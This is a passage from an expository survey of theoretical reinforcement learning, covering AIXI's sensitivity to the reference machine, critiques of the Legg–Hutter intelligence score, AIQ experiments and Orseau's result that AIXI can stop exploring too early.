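The four-bit machine above would raise a predictor's error bound by only 4 for any sequence. But with "always press A" as the dogma, AIXI using the same machine can lose half the attainable reward at every step, forever, in an environment like Prize.

An invariance theorem for AIXI would have to bound how much worse the agent can do when the reference machine changes, based on the length of the interpreter. The dogmatic prior rules out any useful bound of this kind. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behavior depends on the choice of machine.

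A predictor sees the next bit regardless of its guess, so it recovers after the initial errors caused by a bad prior. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) lists this kind of convergence, in which different priors come to agree as data accumulate, as one reply to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

For AIXI, this reply works only for the actions it takes, because on-policy convergence covers only those. A dogmatic prior stops AIXI from taking the actions that would correct the prior.

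### Are these priors too strange to matter?

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. On the indifference machine, every program is longer than m bits. On the dogmatic machine, most programs check whether the agent follows one particular policy. Few people would expect an ordinary programming language to behave like this, and the theorems don't show that one would, but they do show that a universal prior can be unreasonable. Excluding the bad priors requires a further criterion, and attempts to find a natural reference machine have not produced an agreed criterion.

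The objection is also weaker against milder cases. Instead of an obedience check, the toy example needs only a slightly shorter program for an environment in which pressing the wrong button breaks the machine. Such environments are ordinary, and their exact weights vary between programming languages.

Another defence is that AIXI is behaving sensibly. An agent that assigns a 93% probability to B leading to hell should avoid B, and most people would want a powerful machine to be that careful. On this view, a prior encodes knowledge, and an agent with false "knowledge" will do badly. This is right as a defence of maximizing expected reward, but it gives up the idea that made AIXI attractive, which was that a universal prior could represent near-total ignorance and the agent could learn the rest from experience. Someone would instead have to put sound knowledge about which actions are dangerous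 into the prior.

A designer could also exclude environments containing hell from the class. For some classes in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes, Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies guarantees that a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon grows without limit learns to act optimally, whatever weights it starts with. But the agent is then no longer universal, and the guarantee fails if the real world contains a trap.

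#### Shortening the horizon

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward, because such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it."

This explanation is incomplete because the punishment in D begins with the disobedient step itself, so even an agent with a one-step horizon can lose reward by disobeying. In the prediction task, such an agent escapes the dogma because a wrong answer earns a reward of exactly 0. Once it has learned that the dogma's answer is wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying at that step, so even a small chance of reward from the other answer is better. The reward of 1 that follows then rules out D permanently.

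The short horizon doesn't help if following the dogma gives some reward at every step. In the toy class under the dogmatic prior, A gives 0.5 immediately, while B has only a 2% chance of giving any reward, so the agent presses A forever. A one-step agent does the same even under the original weights, because B then has a two-in-seven chance of giving 1, and its expected reward of about 0.29 is still less than 0.5. AIXI with a longer horizon tried B under those weights because, if B gave the reward, the agent could collect it at every later step. A short horizon therefore removes the main reason to explore as well as one reason to follow a dogma.

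#### A guided learning phase

An operator could instead take over the agent's controls for a while and force it to try many different actions, and the agent would update on the results as usual. One forced departure from the dogma, followed by any reward above 0, would refute D. More generally, the mixture's predictions converge under any policy, including one the operator imposes. The hope is that agents with different universal priors would end up with much the same beliefs after enough forced variety, although a very strange prior might take extremely long to correct.

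It is hard to know when to end the learning phase. Suppose it lasts N steps. We can build a version of D that punishes only departures from π that occur after step N. During the learning phase, this environment makes the same predictions as ξ, so the forced actions shift no weight away from it. When the operator hands back control, the agent starts to follow π. The original machine is still only 4 bits away from this one for ε = 0.1.

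For a fixed prior, a longer learning phase helps against delayed dogmas of this kind. The prior's total weight is finite, so the share on dogmas that start after step N shrinks towards zero as N grows. But the length required depends on the prior, and no single length works for all priors. The operator would need to know something about how the prior weights the distant future, and the learning phase was supposed to make that sort of knowledge unnecessary.

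Forced exploration can also do harm. Making the agent press B corrects a false belief in Prize, but it eliminates all future reward in Pit, which looks the same until the agent presses B. The operator therefore has to know already which untried actions are safe, or accept the risk on the agent's behalf.

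## The Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine

The Legg–Hutter score, like AIXI's prior, takes its weights from a reference machine. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score when both use the same machine, but its score can be close to the lowest possible when they use different ones. AIXI can therefore have the top score even with a dogmatic prior that makes it earn very little reward.

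### One property with two names

Hutter defined balanced Pareto optimality in 2002, five years before the score appeared in its full form. A policy π has this property if, for every rival policy π′,

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · (V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)) ≥ 0, summed over all environments ν

The sum splits into Υ(π) − Υ(π′), so the condition requires that no other policy has a higher Legg–Hutter score than π. Leike used this to prove that the balanced Pareto optimal policies are exactly the highest-scoring ones.

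AIXI gets the top Legg–Hutter score because it maximizes the same weighted sum that the score computes. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that they derived the score from an ordering of agents in Hutter's 2005 book, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence in its favour. If the measure uses different weights from AIXI's, AIXI maximizes a different sum from the one the measure computes.

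### Two environments that trade places

We call the two mirror-image heaven-and-hell environments A-heaven and B-heaven, after the first action each rewards. Suppose that on machine U, the shortest program for A-heaven has 2 bits and the shortest for B-heaven has 5. A second machine, U′, works like U, except that programs of up to 5 bits that run A-heaven on U run B-heaven on U′, and vice versa. There are at most 32 programs this short, so U′ needs only a small table to make the swap. On U′, A-heaven has complexity 5 and B-heaven has complexity 2, and all other environments keep the complexities they had on U.

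| Policy | Value in A-heaven | Value in B-heaven | Contribution to score on U | Contribution to score on U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Starts with B | 0 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

If the two policies have the same weighted total over all other environments, the one that starts with A scores about 0.22 higher than the other on U and lower by the same amount on U′.

The toy class of Plain, Prize and Pit shows the same reversal for AIXI itself. With the first reference machine, trying B once scored 0.475 and always pressing A scored 0.4375. With a second machine that swaps the program lengths of Prize and Pit, trying B once scores 0.35, while always pressing A still scores 0.4375. The first machine's AIXI is no longer balanced Pareto optimal under the second machine, and the second machine's AIXI never presses B.

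### A finite table comes close to any score

No computable policy reaches exactly the highest or lowest score on any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score a policy can attain.

For γ = 0.9 and any deterministic policy π, we can build a new policy that follows a table of π's actions for the first 44 steps and presses A at every later step. By the effective-horizon bound, the values of the two policies differ by at most 0.01 in every environment, so their scores also differ by at most 0.01 on every machine. A longer table gives a smaller bound.

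If the environment has two possible responses at each step, the table has about 18 trillion entries, one for each sequence of up to 43 responses. Some finite table matches AIXI, though it may be impossible to work out which one, and a program can store any finite table. For a stochastic policy, the table holds rounded probabilities. If rounding changes the agent's choice with probability at most 0.0001 at each step, it changes the value by at most 0.0044 over 44 steps.

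Legg and Hutter had already accepted that a lookup table could count as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests of intelligence because a machine could pass for a human in conversation by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care how an agent worked internally, as long as it succeeded in a wide range of environments.

### An AIXI with almost the lowest score

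The first of Leike and Hutter's three corollaries about the Legg–Hutter score is that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score near the minimum when a different reference machine defines the score.

A policy that minimizes expected reward in the universal mixture has the lowest score. In the toy class, this policy presses B first, switches to A if B gave a reward, and otherwise keeps pressing B. It earns 0.55 in Prize and nothing in the other two environments, so its score is 0.1375.

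The proof uses a table of the minimizer's first 44 actions on machine U. The policy that follows this table is computable, so a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate it for 44 steps. This AIXI's score on U is then within 0.01 of the minimum.

### A measure that gives AIXI almost nothing

For the second corollary, we keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is A. We take the environment in which A as the first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven.

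We now build a machine that reads the first 7 bits of each program. If all of them are 0, it runs the rest of the program on U. Otherwise, it runs the environment that punishes A. This environment gets 127/128 of the weight, and the environments run on U share the remaining 1/128. AIXI then scores at most 1/128, or about 0.008, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.992. Reading more bits brings these scores as close to 0 and 1 as we like.

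The same construction works against any policy whose first action is certain. Leike's 2016 version covers only a deterministic AIXI, because an AIXI that broke a tie between two actions with a coin flip would reach heaven half the time.

A 7-bit interpreter is enough to run U's programs on this machine, so only a very strict limit on interpreter length would exclude it, as with the simplest dogmas.

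AIXI has no evidence about its first action, so its low score on this measure does not show that it reasons badly. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which a questioner hands over a $10 note after each "yes" but shoots the player for saying "yes" in the 13th round. They call "yes" in that round the most intelligent choice, though not the most successful one. Their measure deals with such cases by averaging over many environments, which works only if the perverse ones have little weight, but here a perverse environment has almost all the weight.

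### A machine on which doing nothing is nearly best

The third corollary is that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum on some reference machine.

This follows because a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's value within ε of the policy's in every environment, and AIXI has the top score on its own reference machine.

The top score may be low on such a machine, since AIXI earns little more there than the policy it follows. We can avoid this with a more direct construction that gives 99% of the weight to a single environment. In this environment, the reward is 1 as long as the agent does nothing and 0 forever from the step at which it first acts. Doing nothing then scores at least 0.99, and a policy that acts at the first step scores at most 0.01.

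On the indifference machine with a 44-bit mask, every policy, computable or not, has a Legg–Hutter score within 0.01 of the maximum.

### A gap in the scores

Computable policies come close to every attained score, but the attained scores need not fill the range between the minimum and the maximum. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the environment A-heaven has a weight of 0.999 and an ordinary universal mixture has the remaining 0.001. A deterministic policy scores above 0.999 if it starts with A and below 0.001 if it starts with B, so no deterministic policy scores in between. Everything a policy does and learns after its first action can change its score by at most 0.001.

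The 2015 paper considered only deterministic policies. In 2016 Leike showed that stochastic policies fill the gap. Suppose that an agent follows AIXI with probability p and the reward minimizer otherwise, choosing between them once, at the start. Its score is

p × maximum + (1 − p) × minimum

which takes every value between the two as p goes from 0 to 1. In the example, a score of 0.5 requires p to be about 0.5. An agent with this score need not be moderately capable in any environment. It may be one that goes to heaven half the time and to hell the other half.

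### What invariance still guarantees

The invariance theorem does give a bound on the score. If an interpreter of c bits runs U's programs on U′, no environment's complexity is more than c bits higher on U′ than on U. Each weight is therefore at least 2^(−c) times its old value. Since values are never negative, the same holds for the whole sum:

Υ(π) on U′ ≥ 2^(−c) · Υ(π) on U

For c = 10, the factor is 1/1024, so a policy that scores 0.9 on U is guaranteed only about 0.0009 on U′. Such losses can occur. In the example of the policies that start with A and B, no complexity rises by more than 3 bits, and the two environments' contribution to the score of the policy that starts with A drops by a factor of 2³, from 1/4 to 1/32.

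The bound is also of little use for ranking policies. Suppose that the interpreter in the other direction is also 10 bits long. For the bound to guarantee that a policy ahead on U stays ahead on U′, its score on U must be more than 2²⁰ times the other's, or about a million times. But every policy earns 1 in heaven. If heaven's shortest program has 10 bits, all scores on U lie between 1/1024 and 1, so no policy can be a million times ahead of another, and the bound cannot settle any comparison.

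Comparisons between two agents' scores are less robust to a change of reference machine because the difference between the scores contains both positive and negative terms, and a new machine can enlarge the negative terms and shrink the positive ones. In sequence prediction, the machine's effect fades over time, but it doesn't here because the score is a single number calculated from the start.

### Legg and Hutter's position in 2007

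Legg and Hutter recognized that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, even though the weights are invariant up to a multiplicative constant. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity as one remedy, for example by limiting its number of states and symbols. They expected a switch between simple machines to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents. They also thought that natural choices of machine would rank the simple agents in their examples in much the same order. They acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

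Legg and Hutter are less cautious elsewhere in the paper. They state that the score does not depend on any subjective criteria, and they rate it as both unbiased and objective in a table comparing eleven tests and definitions of intelligence. They also rejected geometric discounting because it would have required choosing a value for γ. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, "not a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter," but the reference machine is also a free parameter.

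In 2009 Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is unbiased only if there is some constraint on the choice of universal machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), also by Hibbard, restates the theorem behind this. For any environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a machine on which every policy π satisfies

½ · V(π, μ) ≤ Υ(π) < ½ · V(π, μ) + ε

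A single environment of our choice thus determines every agent's score almost completely. For ε = 0.001, we can build such a machine by letting the one-bit program 1 run μ and making every other program begin with ten zeros. Then μ has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have weight at most 1/1024.

The theorem can overturn one of Legg and Hutter's own rankings. They ranked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple learner that keeps statistics on which actions paid off, because chess is only one complex environment among many. If μ is chess, and Deep Blue's value there is 0.9 and the learner's is 0.1, Deep Blue scores about 0.45 and the learner about 0.05.

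### Is the score "entirely subjective"?

Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective" in their abstract and "highly subjective" later in the paper. The stronger phrase is justified if every universal machine is acceptable. If two policies' values differ in some environment, each policy beats the other somewhere, because every policy is Pareto optimal. A machine that gives enough weight to an environment where one of them wins will rank that policy higher, so their order depends on the choice of machine.

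Once the reference machine is fixed, however, the score involves no personal judgement. "Relative", Leike and Hutter's word for AIXI as a theory of intelligence, therefore describes the score better than "subjective".

The corollaries also leave open how much scores would differ between the machines people would actually choose. They show that bad machines exist, some with short interpreters, but the 2015 proofs don't address Legg and Hutter's proposal to limit states and symbols. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) called the dependence on the machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem", though agents ranked as expected on the one simple machine it tried.

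Reasonable reference machines may not always agree. If each machine can simulate the other with a 100-bit interpreter, an environment of complexity 1,000 on one machine stays simpler than an environment of complexity 1,500 when both are measured on the other. But both environments have negligible weight. Environments with short programs have the largest individual weights, and a difference of a few bits can reverse their order.

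*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this emphasis on simple environments as a second problem with the score, besides its dependence on the machine. It objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but performance in the rest almost completely determines the score. Whether this holds also depends on the machine. On an indifference machine with a 100-bit mask, every program is longer than 100 bits, so no environment has a complexity of 100 or less.

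Some rankings could still survive a partial agreement about the machine. In the toy class, trying B once scores higher than always pressing A exactly when

weight of Prize > weight of Pit + 0.1 × weight of Plain

People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on this ranking if the weights from all their machines satisfy the inequality. The original weights satisfy it, since 0.25 is more than 0.125 + 0.05.

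## Attempts to fix the reference machine and to measure universal intelligence

The reference machines that make AIXI perform badly and overturn Legg–Hutter rankings look contrived. A definition of a natural machine that excluded them would fix both AIXI's prior and the weights in the Legg–Hutter score. Some researchers have looked for such a definition, while others have picked one simple machine and tested agents on it.

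### Weighting machines by how easily others simulate them

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) starts from the idea that strange machines should be hard to simulate. For example, given an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin flips, a second machine could print s when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, run the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. The second machine can simulate the ordinary one by adding one bit to each program. Simulating the second machine on the ordinary one takes about a million bits, because the program has to contain s.

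Müller used this asymmetry to define a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine receives a random first bit. With that bit fixed, it behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit. The walk always moves from the strange machine above to the ordinary one. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, with a fixed long-run probability of being at each machine, those probabilities could serve as natural weights for the machines.

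No such distribution exists. Müller proved this with an endless chain of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal because a run of zeros always leads to an ordinary one. But the chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the chance of never leaving is

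1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29

The walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, and each time it does, it has a 29% chance of drifting down the chain forever. The long-run probability of being at any particular machine is therefore zero.

A second proof explains the failure better. Suppose we relabel the outputs of all machines with a computable rule that swaps strings. The relabelled machines simulate one another exactly as the originals did, so a stationary distribution would have to give a string and its relabelled version the same probability. Different rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, so all of these strings would have the same probability, which could only be zero.

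Stationary distributions do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one chosen universal machine whenever a chosen word appears in the input. With a ten-bit word, the chosen machine gets a weight of at least 1/1024. But both the word and the machine are arbitrary, and relabelling the outputs of the whole set produces another set that works equally well.

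Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode the same objects as strings. For example, a description of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. This argument covers all possible methods, whereas the theorems cover only the random walk. Giving more weight to simpler encodings would again require a reference machine to compare their simplicity.

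### Requiring short interpreters in both directions

A less ambitious proposal is to accept a reference machine only if it and an agreed machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only replaces the choice of reference machine with the choice of agreed machine.

The two-way requirement also discards the asymmetry that Müller used. In his example, one of the two interpreters between the ordinary machine and the strange one needs a million bits, so the requirement excludes whichever machine we didn't start from. We therefore can't use it to determine which machine is strange.

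### Symmetry

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards range from −1 to 1 and propose that the reference machine should give every environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. They call such a machine symmetric.

Any universal machine can be made symmetric, given a suitable encoding of histories. The new machine reads one extra bit at the start of each program, which determines whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards then scores 0, because its rewards in each environment cancel those in the reversed version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random policy correspondingly scores one half if the weights sum to 1.

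In the toy class, the mirror image of a reward r is 1 − r, and Plain and Prize are mirror images of each other. The mirror image of Pit is a new environment, Windfall, in which B gives reward 1 and, after the first press of B, both buttons give reward 1 forever. With the extra bit, Plain and Prize both have 2-bit programs, and Pit and Windfall have 4-bit programs.

| Policy | Plain (weight 1/4) | Prize (1/4) | Pit (1/16) | Windfall (1/16) | Score |
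|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Try B once, then keep to B only if it paid | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.425 |

The two policies that ignore rewards each score half of the total weight, which is 0.625. Trying B once is now better than always pressing A, however much weight Pit has, because Windfall has the same weight and cancels it out. Symmetry thus removes one of the reversals from the previous section, but only by assuming that permanent windfalls are as likely as permanent disasters. People who worry about traps have no reason to accept that assumption.

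Symmetry doesn't exclude dogmatic priors either. An environment might give reward 1 at the first step, whatever the agent does, and from then on respond to any departure from "always press A" with reward 0 forever. Its mirror image gives reward 0 at the first step and responds to any departure with reward 1 forever. A symmetric machine can split most of its weight equally between the two. If the first reward is 1, the agent rules out the mirror image, and the risk of getting 0 forever can keep it pressing A as long as A yields reasonably high rewards.

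The same method works for the names of actions. Alexander and Hutter leave as an exercise the proof that any machine can be changed so that swapping the names of actions never affects complexity. The environments A-heaven and B-heaven then have equal weight, so this pair gives neither first action an advantage. This doesn't conflict with Müller's result, because probability can be shared equally among a finite set of action names but not among an infinite set of strings.

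Symmetry therefore narrows the choice of machine but does not determine it. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as possibly an inherently desirable property of a machine, but describes such properties as elusive. Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. Someone who wants to measure chess ability could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This is reasonable for measuring a particular skill, but it gives up on a single universal scale.

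### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned the score into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a language with only eight instructions, which move a pointer along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, handle input and output, and mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

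Every sequence of BF instructions is a valid program, which makes it easy to sample environments. The test generates random bits until it reaches an end-of-program symbol. A program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so simple environments appear more often. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over the sampled programs. Unlike the original score, this method counts all programs that produce an environment, not only the shortest.

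At each step, the program receives the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. Its first output symbol becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. The test discards programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps per interaction, since no general method can determine whether a slow program will ever finish. It also discards programs that never read input or never write output. An extra bit determines whether the rewards are reversed, as in a symmetric machine, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

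Legg and Veness didn't discount rewards. They considered discounting wasteful for a test of learning, because it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned the most. They used episodes of fixed length instead, up to 100,000 steps, and tested six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq keeps track of the average reward for each action and usually picks the best, ignoring observations.
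- Q(0) uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI with a limited class of world models and plans by simulating possible futures.

At 100,000 steps, the agents' scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness had expected. The order was the same in shorter episodes except for MC-AIXI, which learned more slowly than the others. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Giving its model a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8, although the error bars left this uncertain.

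The sampled environments were not all trivial. Almost 40% of the programs had at most 10 symbols, but many had 20 or more, and programs of about 30 symbols often produced behaviour that Legg and Veness couldn't make sense of. To reduce the error in the average, they sampled more heavily from programs of 20 to 40 symbols and corrected for the oversampling.

Legg and Veness also made small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5 and swapping the order of reward and observation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. They treated this as encouraging, though they had tried only one basic machine. They expected agents good with lists to score higher on a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, and agents good with logical rules to score higher on one resembling Prolog.

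They expected AIXI itself to score highly on any machine if it could first train on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later work on the dogmatic prior casts doubt on this, because AIXI could keep following its dogma throughout training.

#### Replications with other settings

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. With the default five symbols, the scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original experiments at 1,000 steps and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, but Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it. Ranked by their best scores, the agents were in the same order as in the original experiments.

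MC-AIXI's score depended heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 configurations, which averaged 47.5 points in the longest episodes. Those that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.4.

Contrary to the original report, the order of the agents also changed when the machine had 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols. As the number of available actions grew, every agent's score fell except Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell most. Vadinský suggested that the agents' settings might have been too closely suited to the five-symbol machine. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the change came from the machine and how much from the tuning. Changing the number of observation cells had little effect on any agent except MC-AIXI.

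In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. Thus even minor changes to a simple machine can alter how agents rank in practice, at least when nobody retunes them.

### Replacing the weights

Hibbard questioned whether simple environments should have the most weight. There is a case for preferring short programs when they are candidate answers in a prediction problem, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions. However, if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

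He therefore considered a finite version of the measure, in which each environment is a machine whose number of internal states lies between two limits. The lower limit prevents a few very simple environments from dominating the score, and the upper limit keeps the number of environments finite. Environments with the same number of states get equal weight.

This even-handedness can make the measure useless. Hibbard proved that if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards (0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1). For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for an action in some state, the class contains another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. An agent can't tell the two apart until it has taken the action, and it never returns to that state to use what it learned. Hibbard argued that the physical universe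 satisfies this condition, because irreversible processes prevent it from ever returning to exactly the same state.

A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which the past helps predict the future. Hibbard proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. Numerical programs often give similar responses to similar actions, as the physical world does. This proposal excludes a machine that gives half the weight to one environment chosen by the designer. But someone still has to choose the language and the two limits, and Hibbard judges those choices by how well the environments resemble our world. The result would measure competence in worlds like ours, which may be more useful than a universal measure.

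Newer tests keep the link with program length but apply it to current AI systems. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose an open-ended test of frontier models that focuses on compression and prediction and avoids questions designed around human knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so a practical test must estimate it, and the choice of estimate raises much the same problem as the choice of reference machine. Testing prediction alone also leaves out exploration, a criticism Legg and Veness made of an earlier test, the C-test, in which test-takers continue letter sequences.

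### Exact scores and hyperreal numbers

Nobody can compute the infinite sum behind the Legg–Hutter score for an ordinary agent on an ordinary machine. Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, found exact scores by building machines that are symmetric except for one environment μ and its mirror image. For an agent that ignores rewards, all other environments cancel out. If μ has a 1-bit program and its mirror image a 2-bit program, the agent's score is

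(1/2 − 1/4) × its total reward in μ

They then chose a "Garden of Eden" as μ. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it if it ever takes a forbidden action. Over an infinite time, an agent that takes this action with probability 1% at each step is certain to take it eventually, and so is one that takes it with probability 99%, so both score 0. But after 100 steps, the first agent has a 37% chance of still having its reward, while the second has almost none.

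Alexander and Pedersen attribute the tie to the real numbers being too coarse. They propose using hyperreal numbers as scores, which include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real. They keep the whole sequence of an agent's expected rewards after 1 step, 2 steps and so on, rather than only its limit. The 1% agent is ahead from the first action onward, so it gets the higher score, though both scores are infinitesimal.

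This solves a separate problem, so the weights still depend entirely on the choice of machine. It also adds another arbitrary choice, that of an ultrafilter, which is a rule for deciding which sets of time steps count as a majority. If two agents keep overtaking each other forever, their order can depend on which ultrafilter is used. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but cannot construct one.

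Discounting removes the paradox more simply. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the 1% agent has a value of 0.92 in the garden and the 99% agent 0.10. Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge this option but note that Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided discount factors. They also conjecture that similar paradoxes occur on more familiar machines, where the sums are too hard to calculate.

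### What a test score can establish

An AIQ score estimates an agent's average reward over programs from one language, in episodes of one length. A difference between two agents' scores for the same language and episode length is meaningful if it exceeds the sampling error. In Vadinský's comparison with the original results, the error was about 0.6 points for the simpler agents and nearly 2 points for MC-AIXI.

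Changing the episode length can change the conclusion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, which use neural networks. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning, but with little training the scores differed greatly.

A score is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Legg and Veness judged their test partly by whether it ranked agents as they expected, so the ranking can't independently confirm those expectations. They discuss another test, by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), in which humans did no better than simple Q-learning, though few would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a human. The test's environments had at most nine states with random transitions between them, and Legg and Veness suspected that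 such patterns suit algorithms better than people. Agreement across several quite different languages would be better evidence, and Legg and Veness called for tests on further machines.

Rare failures also have little effect on the average. An environment that comes up once in a million samples has only a 1% chance of appearing in a simple random sample of 10,000 programs. Even if the AIQ were calculated exactly, the difference between the best and worst possible behaviour in that environment would change it by only 0.0002 points. And because every episode starts afresh, an agent that falls into a trap in one episode can still earn full reward in the next. An agent can therefore score highly even if it habitually tries actions that would be fatal outside the test.

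## Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality judges an agent in each environment separately, so it doesn't depend on how environments are weighted, as an average score does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, attribute to Hutter's 2005 book the conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted the conjecture by showing that, whatever universal prior AIXI uses, there is a computable environment in which this shortfall does not shrink to zero.

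Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent decides in a principled way how much to explore. AIXI does this by comparing expected rewards, but it can reach a point after which exploring never has the higher expected reward.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Orseau's theorem uses on-policy convergence, the result that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. This holds for much the same reason as Solomonoff's error bound. If the true environment is deterministic and has a prior weight of 1/8, Bayes' rule doubles that weight whenever the mixture gives the actual response a probability of 50%. This can happen at most three times, because the weight cannot exceed 1. In the long run, the mixture must give a probability close to 1 to everything the agent will see.

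Hutter had proved that the agent's value estimates converge on average, and Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability 1, in stochastic environments too. The result applies only to the policy the agent is following, whichever that is, so the agent may never learn the value of actions it doesn't try.

### Orseau's proof

The proof, in Leike's version, uses an environment that we can call Detour. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B sends the agent on a detour with no reward, after which it returns to the same two buttons. If the agent presses B at step t, the detour lasts until only 1/t of the discounted weight remains. Its length therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks:

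| Step at which the agent presses B | Weight left after the detour | Length with γ = 0.9 | Approximate length with weights proportional to 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 22 steps | 90 steps |
| 100 | 0.01 | 44 steps | 9,900 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 66 steps | 999,000 steps |

Suppose that AIXI is in Detour, that Detour has a prior weight of 1/8, and that AIXI keeps pressing B from time to time forever. This leads to a contradiction:

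1. Detour is deterministic and true, so its weight never falls below 1/8.
2. Pressing A forever is worth 0.5 in Detour. Whenever AIXI is at the buttons, it must therefore expect at least 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.0625 from its best policy, even if every other environment pays nothing.
3. When AIXI presses B at step t, its true value is at most 1/t. From step 100 on, that is at most 0.01.
4. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate approaches the true value. If it pressed B infinitely often, the estimate would have to drop below 0.0625 at some of those presses, which step 2 rules out.

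AIXI therefore presses B only finitely often. Let t₀ be a step after its last detour. A second environment, Late Heaven, behaves exactly like Detour before t₀, but from then on B leads to heaven. AIXI sees the same history in both environments, so it keeps pressing A in Late Heaven too. It gets 0.5 at every step there, while pressing B would give it 1 forever.

The shortfall is one half at every step from t₀ on, so its running average also tends to one half, and AIXI is neither strongly nor weakly asymptotically optimal. Late Heaven is computable because its program only has to store the number t₀, even if nobody can work out its value. If AIXI breaks ties at random, the time of its last detour may be random too. We can then choose t₀ late enough that AIXI fails with probability as close to 1 as we like, which still refutes the conjecture.

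Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent eventually treats its current policy as good enough. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes the agent as treating the expected payoff as too small to justify further exploration.

### A button that may start to pay

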